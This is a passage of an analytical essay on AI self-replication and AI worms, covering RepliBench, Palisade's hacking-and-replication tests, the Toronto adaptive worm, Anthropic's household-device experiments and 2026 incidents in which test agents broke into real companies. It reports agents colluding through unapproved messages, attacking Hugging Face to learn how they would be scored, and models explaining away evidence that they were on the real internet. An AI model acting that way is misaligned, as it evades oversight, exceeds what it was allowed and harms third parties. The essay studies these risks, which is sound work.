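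The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench to test the parts of replication one at a time. The post *RepliBench* lists four abilities an AI would need: obtaining a copy of its own weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing itself on new machines, and keeping its access to those machines while avoiding human control. Twenty evaluations test these abilities, in sealed environments with simulated banks and cloud providers where possible.

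AISI first tested seven leading models. The best scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of 20 when AISI used only the hardest versions of the tasks. Each score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that fails 93 per cent of its attempts at a task still scores just over 50 per cent. But the scores may understate what the models could do, because some models refused tasks when they noticed that the setting was simulated, or claimed to have finished work they had not started.

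The models handled cloud providers' websites well but struggled to set up lasting copies of themselves. They failed completely at an identity check of the kind banks use.

AISI claims that a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but not that a model that can do them all would be able to replicate in practice. One reason such a model might still fail is that each extra stage adds another chance of failure. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four stages and any failure ended the attempt, it would get through all four only 13 per cent of the time. A real attempt would also have to go unnoticed throughout.

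The best-known RepliBench results appear in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. On the 11 of 20 evaluations covered, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025. This shows rapid progress on simplified versions of the tasks that replication requires, but it does not mean that an AI had a 60 per cent chance of replicating. The best models were still worse at the later stages, installing copies and keeping them running, than at obtaining money and computing power. AISI judged that models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, but it made that judgement before the two studies of 2026.

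### Palisade's test of the whole sequence

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested hacking and self-replication together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. A model had to break into another computer, install a complete language model and its harness there, and get the copy to answer questions. Past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed autonomous replication as an ability that required safeguards.

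Palisade's reported success rates exclude runs in which a model refused the task. The right-hand column below shows the rates with those runs included. The last number in each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Working copy, refusals excluded | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
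| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

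Excluding refusals makes sense when testing ability, particularly with open-weight models, because users can train the refusals away. The column with all runs better shows what happens when someone simply asks an unmodified model.

The rise from 6 to 81 per cent took nine months, measured by the models' release dates, and is much too large to be chance. The Qwen models copied themselves, but Palisade had the Claude and GPT models install a copy of Qwen, because their own weights are out of reach on their developers' servers. The Claude and GPT results show that these models can break in and set up a working AI, which is most of the task, but not that they can obtain their own weights.

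The smallest of the four Qwen models did best, so size is a poor guide to ability. The comparison is imperfect, because Palisade ran the largest model in a different harness.

Palisade also tested whether a copy could go on to make another. In a series of trials with Qwen3.5-122B, each stage started from a copy that had already succeeded, and the success rate was 9 per cent at the second machine and 6 per cent at the third. At these rates, a chain with one attempt at each stage would complete all three stages about once in 1,000 tries. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to three further machines in turn, taking 2 hours and 41 minutes. The four machines were on three continents, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The researchers had prepared each target in advance, and they ended the experiment after the third copy. The demonstration shows that a chain of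 copies is possible, but the Qwen3.5-122B trials give a better idea of how unreliable such a chain was.

Palisade acknowledges that it made the task easy. Each target had one simple weakness and no defences, and it held information that would help an intruder go further, which real websites rarely expose. The researchers told the model which machine to attack. Every target also had the powerful graphics processors (GPUs) that a language model needs and enough storage for the model's weights, which take up about 119 gigabytes for the largest Qwen. Few computers on the internet have such hardware, and Palisade thinks that finding vulnerable ones that do would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

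Outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* add that the models copied themselves because people told them to, and that moving so much data across a monitored network would look suspicious. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the result "more a worm with a planner attached". Palisade had already answered the point about data, saying that companies that work with AI routinely move large models, and that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas a typical company takes ten days to detect an intrusion. This answer is fair for companies that work with AI, but an unexplained 119-gigabyte transfer would stand out at most others.

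Palisade measured *p*, the chance in the growth formula that an attempt succeeds, on targets it chose. It did not measure how many suitable targets a copy could find, or how quickly people would remove the copies. A success rate of 33 per cent, or even 81 per cent, therefore does not show whether a population of such copies would grow or die out.

### The Toronto worm

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues came closer to testing a population in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). The team, led from the University of Toronto, built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller devices. The researchers planted at least one known weakness in each machine. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm from one additional machine and left it alone for seven days. The worm used a single open-weight model from 2025, which was small enough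 to run on one GPU and which the researchers did not train further.

Across 15 runs, the worm correctly identified the weakness on an average of 31.3 of the 33 machines, gained full control of 23.1 and started a copy of itself on 20.4. The copies reached an average of 5.1 generations, and two runs reached a seventh. Many news reports said that the worm broke into nearly three quarters of the network, repeating the paper's figure of 73.8 per cent. That figure appears to be the 23.1 machines as a share of the 31.3 whose weakness the worm had identified. On average, the worm gained full control of 70 per cent of all 33 machines.

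The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of queries to the language model. Mirai, by comparison, doubled every 76 minutes in its early hours. The Toronto worm's growth was roughly linear at first, at about three machines a day, and then slowed. The argument from spread depends on compounding growth, which these runs do not show, but a network of 33 machines may be too small for compounding to appear before the easy targets run out.

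Repeated attempts made up for some of the worm's lack of skill. Only 44 per cent of its attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but when one copy failed, others tried again. Around ten machines were never taken over during the week, although each had a weakness that the worm could in principle have used. If every attempt had an independent 44 per cent chance, five attempts would be enough to take over a machine about 94 per cent of the time. The average rate therefore combines machines that were easy to take over with others on which trying again did little good.

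The worm adapted on its own, which no earlier worm in this history did. David Lie, a University of Toronto computer scientist who was not on the team, told Scientific American, in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads*, that because the worm uses AI, "it can learn". It adjusted during an attempt, changed its approach when one failed, and passed what it found to other copies, but the model's weights never changed. On several occasions the worm also altered its own code after a failure. The researchers therefore enforced its containment from outside the machines it could control, and they checked those machines directly instead of relying on the worm's own records.

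The researchers also tested the worm on three machines with weaknesses made public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm used published information about these weaknesses to take full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Guan and colleagues fear that a worm able to use new disclosures within days would leave most organisations too little time to install a patch. The result makes this a reasonable worry, but the network was sealed, so the worm had to work from information the researchers had made available to it.

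The main results are less complete than they seem because the worm did not have to install its language model as it spread. The researchers had only 30 GPUs for all their simulated networks, so the worm copied only its harness to new machines, and every copy sent its queries to a shared pool of model servers. The researchers tested installing the model separately, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues say that relying on the shared pool did not inflate the number of machines reached, but may have made the spread look faster. Their claim that such a worm could sustain itself on stolen computing power, at no extra cost to the attacker, therefore combines an experiment on spreading with one on installing the model, and neither showed a worm doing both for a week.

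### How much the harness contributed

Earlier evaluations found small models too weak to be a serious danger in cyberattacks. Guan and colleagues suggest that those evaluations did not separate two things a model needs: information, which comes partly from its training and partly from what it is given at the time, and the ability to reason and make decisions. They believe that small models already reason and decide well enough, and did badly mainly because they had absorbed less specialised knowledge. In the Toronto study, the harness supplied the missing information when the model needed it.

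The worm's results give this hypothesis some support. The model correctly identified the weakness in 82 per cent of attempts. In two thirds of the failed attempts to take control, it found the right weakness and chose a suitable approach but then wrote faulty code.

That pattern also exposes a gap in the argument, because writing correct code is a skill, distinct from both having information and making good decisions. The paper attributes these errors to the limits of a small model. A lack of information may have been the main problem before the researchers built the harness, but it was not afterwards.

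The model kept making mistakes when it tried to install copies of the worm, so the researchers wrote software in the harness to do much of that work. Partly because of this software, the worm copied itself to 88 per cent of the machines it had taken over. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* acknowledges that building such a worm "still demands technical expertise".

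A harness is in this respect another form of stored intelligence, like the NSA's attack code. A single patch protected a machine from the NSA's code, but the Toronto harness is much harder to make obsolete because it stores a general way of working. It helped a model exploit many different weaknesses, including some that became public after the model was trained.

Guan and colleagues also endorse the view that "harness design, not raw model capability, is the binding constraint". Other results confirm that harnesses matter. When AISI improved the harness around a leading model, the model's score on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. With its best harness, a model also needed only about 13 per cent as much computation to match its success with an unimproved harness.

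But changing the model while keeping the harness fixed can make a far larger difference. In Palisade's test, scores rose from 6 to 81 per cent across three successive Claude models with the same harness. In the second Fudan study, 21 of 32 models never succeeded in a harness in which others succeeded 70 per cent of the time. The Toronto study used only one model, so its main results can't show how much a better one would have achieved. Together, these studies suggest that a good harness can help a small model do much more than a simple test would show, but only if the model is already good enough to use it.

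The Toronto model only partly fits the idea of a narrow learner. It is small by 2026 standards, but it is a general-purpose language model that can write code and interpret unfamiliar systems. It is far less capable than a person at most tasks, but far more capable than any earlier worm. Its success is good evidence that a worm can adapt without human-level intelligence, but weaker evidence that a worm could adapt with hardly any general ability.

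### The debate over the Toronto study

Critics focused on the test network, where every machine had a planted weakness and could reach every other, and none ran antivirus or monitoring software. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, called it "a target-rich test environment" in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*. He doubted that the worm would work reliably against even a minimally defended company network, and said that basic monitoring could have detected some of its activity.

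The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly made a similar point in Goldman's (2026) Fortune article on the study. He added that a worm carrying its own language model has to move very large files, which defenders can notice, though this will become harder as models get smaller. In The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, described AI systems as "unpredictable and clumsy" and said their odd behaviour can set off defences.

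In the paper, Guan and colleagues concede most of this and explain their choices. They wanted to study how well the worm adapted, so they made sure that there was always a weakness for it to find. They took the weaknesses from standard catalogues of ones that are common or known to be used by attackers. In answers to questions on their laboratory's website, they call the network's layout a "worst-case" one and say that even basic divisions within it would have limited the worm substantially. They agree that defenders could detect the prototype, but attribute this to their decision not to let it hide, and warn that an attacker might let it. They think the limitations show that the prototype is immature, but do not affect the finding that such worms are possible.

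That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the experiment proved nothing, but a weaker defence of the numbers, because the experiment set both of the quantities that normally restrain a worm in the worm's favour. All the machines were vulnerable at the start, and the removal rate was zero throughout. If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness, the worm would use hundreds of queries on each of the other nine and gain nothing. The removal rate was also zero in the Fudan and Palisade studies. Nobody in any of these experiments tried to stop the copies, so the experiments could not test whether people would fail to stop them.

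Some claims about the worm are also too strong. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that defending against it takes "a perfectly secure system". But to stop an outbreak, defenders need only find and remove copies faster than the copies multiply. Repairing some machines, dividing up the network and watching for intruders all help with that, and the team's own recommendations would make little sense if only perfect security worked. Papernot is right that no single patch would stop the worm, which is a real difference from WannaCry.

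Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, made a similar complaint about the claim that the worm could target almost any device. He told Live Science that the claim was "technically correct and emotionally misleading", since any device with vulnerable software has always been open to attack by malicious code.

Gary McGraw, who heads a non-profit organisation for AI security, found the result more alarming than the critics did. He told Goldman that it was "bigger than Mythos", Anthropic's restricted model, because an ordinary model that anyone can download had been good enough. His point matters for control, since no company could have ended an outbreak of this worm by closing an account. The need for GPUs is a more practical restraint for now, but it may weaken. *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's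 finding that cheap TV boxes can run capable AI models.

### What the researchers withheld

Guan and colleagues did not name the model they used. They left out important parts of the harness and some details of the experiments, and they have not released the worm's code. They chose not to make improvements that would have made the worm harder to detect and were not needed to show that the threat was credible. Before publishing, they told several Canadian government bodies what they had found and took advice from their university.

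The team published the rest because they think criminals and states are probably doing similar work, and that defenders need time to prepare. Small open-weight models had received much less attention than the most powerful ones, and the team thought policy relied on an untested assumption that the small models were harmless.

The team withheld the parts of the harness that an attacker would most want, but other researchers would need those same parts to separate the model's contribution from the programmers'. The team plans to publish its test network without the worm so that others can try out defences on it. It is also working with the university on a way for vetted researchers to apply for access to the worm itself.

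## Small models copying themselves across household devices

The Toronto worm and Palisade's copies depended on powerful graphics processors, which few machines on the internet have. On 12 October 2026, two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman, published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which reported experiments on whether cheap household devices could be used instead. They concluded that small models "may be months away" from being able to copy themselves across internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes.

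The program they have in mind is closer to what the rival claim describes than anything researchers have tested. It would use a model that is weak by 2026 standards and rely on reaching a great many devices, and it could learn from notes left by earlier copies.

### Three separate results

华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, has a headline announcing that AI had copied itself into smart appliances in a real test. No experiment showed that. The headline runs together results from three experiments, each of which tested something different:

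| Experiment | Result | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Running a 26-billion-parameter model on 15 TV boxes | The model worked, at 0.39 tokens a second | The researchers installed it, and nothing spread |
| Having a 9-billion-parameter model set up an AI model on nine types of hardware | It succeeded on eight | Breaking in and spreading further |
| Releasing an AI worm among eight emulated Android devices | With GLM-5.2 in control, it reached all eight in four of five trials | The devices needed no login, and GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server |

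The 15 TV boxes cost about $55 each, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). None had enough memory for the whole model, a version of Google's Gemma 4, so each ran a small piece of it. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word answer would take about 17 minutes. The arrangement is also fragile, because the model needs every piece. If each box were online 95 per cent of the time, all 15 would be online together only 46 per cent of the time.

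The small model's success on eight of nine hardware types is evidence that such a model can cope with unfamiliar machines, which an ordinary worm can do only if its author prepared for them. But the hardware included a Mac and a high-end gaming graphics card, according to 华尔街见闻, so the result isn't a success rate for household devices. The small model also set up a different model, with 8 billion parameters, rather than a copy of itself.

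Only the third experiment tested spreading. The eight devices were cloud computers that imitated Android devices on a closed network. The worm started on one of them and had to find the others, copy itself to them and get an AI model working on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed the sequence. It reached seven devices in the one trial it did not fully complete. Smaller models managed individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

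With only five trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of a perfect run is wide, from 38 to 96 per cent. But GLM-5.2 reached 39 of a possible 40 devices across those trials, so it was clearly reliable under these conditions.

The worm installed an 8-billion-parameter model on each device, but GLM-5.2 directed the copying from a single separate server because the emulated devices were too small to run it. This matters more than the success rate, because switching off that server would have stopped every copy. The tested worm therefore had the weak point that Zhou and Freeman expect a future worm to lack.

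### Kurtzer's objections

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, dismissed the study the next day. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), he wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. Nolan quotes his claim that the researchers had "engineered" their test "to succeed" and still had not shown what the post's title claimed.

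On hacking, Kurtzer objects that the researchers deliberately left the target devices open. He is right, and Zhou and Freeman had acknowledged this by calling their result an upper bound on real-world success. The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026), a Reuters report, also mentions that the tests removed some security steps. Mirai showed that plenty of real devices are badly protected, but a worm would have to find them among many better-protected ones. The test therefore provides little evidence about the value of *p* outside the laboratory, where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

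He also objected that the researchers explicitly told the programs to spread. This is a good reply to anyone who took the study as evidence that AI models want to escape. It does little to weaken the worm scenario, because the person who writes a worm always decides that it should spread, as Morris did.

The third objection is that the researchers' testing software launched the AI programs. If Kurtzer meant only the first copy, the objection is minor, because somebody has to start the first copy of any worm. It would be serious if the software had also started the later copies, since a program that needs outside help to start each copy is not a worm. According to 华尔街见闻, the AI did everything after the first release, including starting the next generation. Even if so, that AI was GLM-5.2, running on its own server.

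The complaint about self-replication is the most serious. The post's title refers to replication without a datacenter, but no experiment showed a model replicating on cheap devices without a larger computer directing it. Zhou and Freeman can answer that they wrote "may be capable" and disclosed where the controlling model ran. Their results support three separate claims: cheap devices can run a fairly capable model, a small model can set up another on strange hardware, and a larger model can carry out the whole process when nothing resists it. The claim that one small program could soon do all of this is a forecast.

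Other experts were similarly divided. The Dispute Index reports that the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site, raised objections like Kurtzer's. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. Both responses are reasonable, because an experiment that is too easy to demonstrate a present danger can still show when small models begin to pass it.

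### Learning from notes

Kurtzer's objections barely apply to the finding most directly relevant to the rival claim. Zhou and Freeman had small models leave notes for later copies of themselves. Success at one task, getting an AI model running on a device, rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as high as 84 per cent in later ones.

华尔街见闻 reports that the 9-billion-parameter model went through six generations, and that the later ones succeeded between 61 and 84 per cent of the time without retraining. The widely quoted 84 per cent is therefore the best of the later results, though even the worst was 16 percentage points above the starting point, a substantial gain.

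The improvement comes from the notes, so a copy that lost them would presumably fall back to near 45 per cent. The Toronto worm's copies also passed on what they found, but this study measured the benefit of inheriting notes.

That benefit could determine whether a population grows. In a hypothetical example, each copy of a program makes one attempt a day, fails only at the installation step and is removed at a rate of 0.6 per day. With a success rate of 45 per cent, *r* is −0.15 and the population shrinks. With the same model and the same defences but a success rate of 84 per cent, *r* is 0.24 and the population doubles about every three days.

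However, the test covered only installation. Installation notes don't help a copy that cannot get into a device. They are also likely to be most useful on hardware similar to what they describe, so the gain could be smaller for a program that kept encountering new kinds of device.

华尔街见闻 calls the process Lamarckian evolution, after the discarded theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. The term fits the way the copies inherit traits, which matches the prediction in the HUN-REN press release that AI could pass on acquired traits. This kind of inheritance also avoids the problem Hintze raised, that exact copies of a model's weights cannot evolve. But evolution also needs selection, and a rising success rate does not show that copies with better notes left more descendants.

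The researchers also let the small model ask a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, for advice. According to 华尔街见闻, this made no difference because the small model could not work out what to ask when something went wrong. The result probably reflects the small model's inability to describe its problem more than the value of intelligence, since the stronger model could have helped if it had been told what was wrong. Still, it suggests that a weak system can gain more from its predecessor's record of failures than from access to a stronger model.

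### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expect a small model to match GLM-5.2 on this kind of task by the end of 2026. They call the date a rough estimate, and it assumes that small open-weight models will keep improving at the rate they measured. They write that programs that carry their own small model and replicate with it "may be possible soon after".

There is good reason to take the forecast seriously even though small models failed the full test, because improvements compound over a chain of steps. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 80 per cent of the time completes the whole task about 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent a step, it completes the task about 60 per cent of the time. Models that can already do most of the steps could therefore go from usually failing to usually succeeding within one or two releases.

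In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B broke into another machine and installed a working copy of itself in a third of the runs it did not refuse. The model is under the 30-billion-parameter limit that Zhou and Freeman set for small models, so this result seems to contradict the finding that small models cannot yet complete the sequence. The most likely explanation is that Palisade told the model which machine to attack and used targets with powerful graphics processors, whereas in the household-device test a model had to find its targets and cope with awkward hardware. Whether small models can replicate already depends on how easy the targets are to find and run on.

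A trend in general ability may not hold for a particular task, though. As of early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a test in which a small model completed the eight-device sequence. The closest later evidence, from Hintze's November paper, concerns a different kind of replication. Hintze asked 34 models to write a program that trains a tiny new model, which must then reproduce the program. Five of the nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters (Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B). None of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally succeeded, and Hintze concludes that models small enough to run locally cannot yet write the code for their own replication.

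The evidence for the forecast is mixed. One success came from a model under 30 billion parameters, so models of this size can sometimes manage a demanding replication task. But Qwen3.8 27B failed, even though it appears from its version number to be newer than the Qwen model that succeeded, so small models do not improve steadily at everything. The local models' many failures are weaker evidence than they appear, because Hintze ran the models in compressed form and gave several of the larger ones only one conversation each. Writing a training program is also a different skill from installing existing software on an unfamiliar device.

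A small model that matched GLM-5.2 in December would match its performance on open devices. Zhou and Freeman's date is for an ability under simplified conditions, not for the first outbreak.

### Slow, with nothing to switch off

Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days. That is plausible given the speed of the TV boxes and the hundreds of queries the Toronto worm needed per target. A program starting on one device and doubling every three days would take about two months to reach two million devices, whereas Slammer reached nearly all its victims in ten minutes.

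One worry about self-copying models is that they would be hard to shut down. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, and the police can seize the servers that control a botnet. A replicator whose copies each had access to a model on household devices would have no central server to shut down or seize. Its computing power would also be free, as it is for any worm.

A program with no central point can still be stopped. Slammer had none, and owners removed it easily once they knew what to do. But people have to clear the devices one by one or keep the program from entering new ones, and how hard that is depends on who looks after the devices.

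Slower doubling gives defenders more time to find and remove copies. In the growth formula, doubling every three days corresponds to an *r* of about 0.23 per day. Defenders would stop this growth by removing an additional 23 per cent of copies a day, which means finding the average copy within about four days. To stop Mirai in its early hours, when it doubled every 76 minutes, they would have had to find the average copy within about two hours.

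Four days is a generous allowance for a company with a security team, but few people ever inspect a TV box. Owners were cleaning or replacing perhaps 1 per cent of Conficker's machines a day in 2009, a rate that would hardly slow a replicator with an *r* of 0.23, which doubles about every three days. But Mozi's infections lasted only about two days on average, without any organised campaign against them. If the three-day doubling time doesn't already account for removals, losses at Mozi's rate would instead halve the population in less than three days. The forecast of slow but persistent spread therefore depends heavily on how long a copy would survive on a neglected device, which none of the three experiments measured.

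A small model would attract less notice in transit than the large ones experts discussed in Live Science, but it still takes up several gigabytes. According to 华尔街见闻, the researchers suggested that internet providers could notice a TV box repeatedly transferring that much data. Uploads should be especially easy to spot, since a device that plays films has little reason to send gigabytes.

Better basic security would help too. The researchers compare the problem to controlling an epidemic, where an infection dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average. In the growth formula, this happens when *c* × *p* is smaller than *m*. The UK has banned weak default passwords on household devices, which lowers *p* for new devices, though old ones stay in use for years. Being able to work out unfamiliar hardware would not get a program past such measures, because that ability helps only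 once the program is inside. A small model might look for another way in, as the Toronto worm did, but nobody has shown one doing that from a TV box.

The damage a persistent population could do depends partly on its computing power, which the researchers estimate to be modest. 华尔街见闻 reports their calculation for Kimwolf, a botnet that at its peak held more than two million devices, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. Divided into groups of 15, that many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model at once and produce a total of about 80,000 tokens a second, roughly as many as 40 data-centre graphics processors. At the speed measured on the TV boxes, the total would be only about 52,000 tokens a second.

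So a program would have to take over devices in millions of homes to match the computing power of a small fraction of one data centre. That would be of little use for making an AI more capable. Two million devices could still flood a website with traffic, as Mirai did with far fewer, but that kind of attack needs no language model. A model would instead help the program persist by getting it onto new kinds of device after the program's makers had stopped helping, which Mozi and Conficker could not do.

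## Frontier models that entered real systems in 2026

In 2026, frontier models (AI companies' most capable models) broke into other organisations' systems, whereas the small models in the household-device experiments stayed under their researchers' control. The cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all began as tests of hacking ability, and none depended on a model copying itself.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

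The most serious case began in early July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts. Two of the researchers work at METR and the third at Redwood Research. Both are AI safety organisations.

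Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a program by using one particular weakness. The instructions warned that any other approach would fail, but perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks could not be solved the required way. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

About 1,200 agents, many of them with impossible tasks, found an unapproved way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with its public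 models and datasets.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had been looking for the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting to communicate. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test, because they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved their results. Some agents recognised that the attack was unauthorised and refused to help, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at its height took part.

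These findings rely heavily on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack, because Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves. They found errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. This timeline combines its two accounts with the one from Wijk and colleagues:

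- Late May: an OpenAI team saw an agent using unapproved messages, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and decided that they did not need to stop the test.
- 4 to 7 July: the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests.
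- 8 July: agents began leaving messages again.
- 11 to 13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected them and had locked out the last of them by the end of this period.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 and 20 July: a new alert led OpenAI to agents inside its own research systems. It stopped the tests and discovered that its agents had also attacked Hugging Face.
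- 25 July: OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. It found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July.

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems within about two days, while OpenAI took nearly eight weeks from the first signs. Luck may have helped, because many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs.

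OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the claim is better evidence that the monitoring would catch a repeat than that it would catch something new.

### Many agents without replication

Participation on the main board grew quickly, with 53 agents posting there three hours after the first message. The agents did not have to copy themselves because OpenAI had already launched them, so the board could never have more participants than OpenAI chose to launch.

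Sharing information made the group more capable than its members. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached, even with much more time. Crawley and Tanaka had described this effect in theory.

Training may also have reinforced the agents' habit of communicating without authorisation. OpenAI had trained the research model during the months when agents were already communicating, and it later found that unauthorised communication had become more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the model. If training did reinforce the habit, erasing the messages in July could not have removed it. The agents started communicating again about a day after the erasure.

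### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three break-ins, and Anthropic added a fourth on 9 September. In each case, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access on. Anthropic had not told Claude which systems were off limits. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

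| Model | What it reached | How it behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems belonging to third parties | Broke in after it was unable to abandon its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A company's database, including several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the company was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious package, and a security company's database | Explained away evidence that it was on the real internet |
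| Internal research model | A company's online application | Concluded that its target was real, and stopped |

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. Anthropic found the first three incidents within two days of starting its search, but the earliest dated from April. It did not find the fourth, which had happened in January, until August. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Fortune (2026) that the apparent lack of real-time monitoring was concerning.

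Mythos 5 had uploaded its package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed it within about an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. Anthropic reports nothing to suggest that the package could publish more copies of itself, as Shai-Hulud did. The model was preparing another package when its session ran out of time.

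Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. By September it had changed its mind, and it now says the models showed "biased reasoning", by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, and "recklessness" in pursuing their tasks.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run, without the surrounding context, and they judged 79 per cent of the results to have come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised such evidence only three times. Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it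 still acted outside its test about 45 per cent of the time. It gave up its original plan only when told unambiguously that the target was real, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

These replays began partway through the run, so the model may have been continuing what it had already started, and the percentages may not reflect rates in ordinary use. Anthropic found no sign that any of the four models had coordinated with other agents, hidden its actions or pursued a goal beyond its assigned task.

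Better isolation would not have prevented every incident. On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it internet access. According to ComplexDiscovery, the model invented identities and tried to influence people who maintain open-source software. These attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

### Meta, Google and a shared cause

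On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company during a test. A Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) blamed a configuration error by Irregular, the testing company that had also built Anthropic's exercises. Irregular told Reuters that the case involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" (The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, 2026).

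Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also in a test by Irregular. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports Google's explanation that the model mistook the companies' websites for part of its exercise. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini took no information. Google confirmed the breaches in September, only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them.

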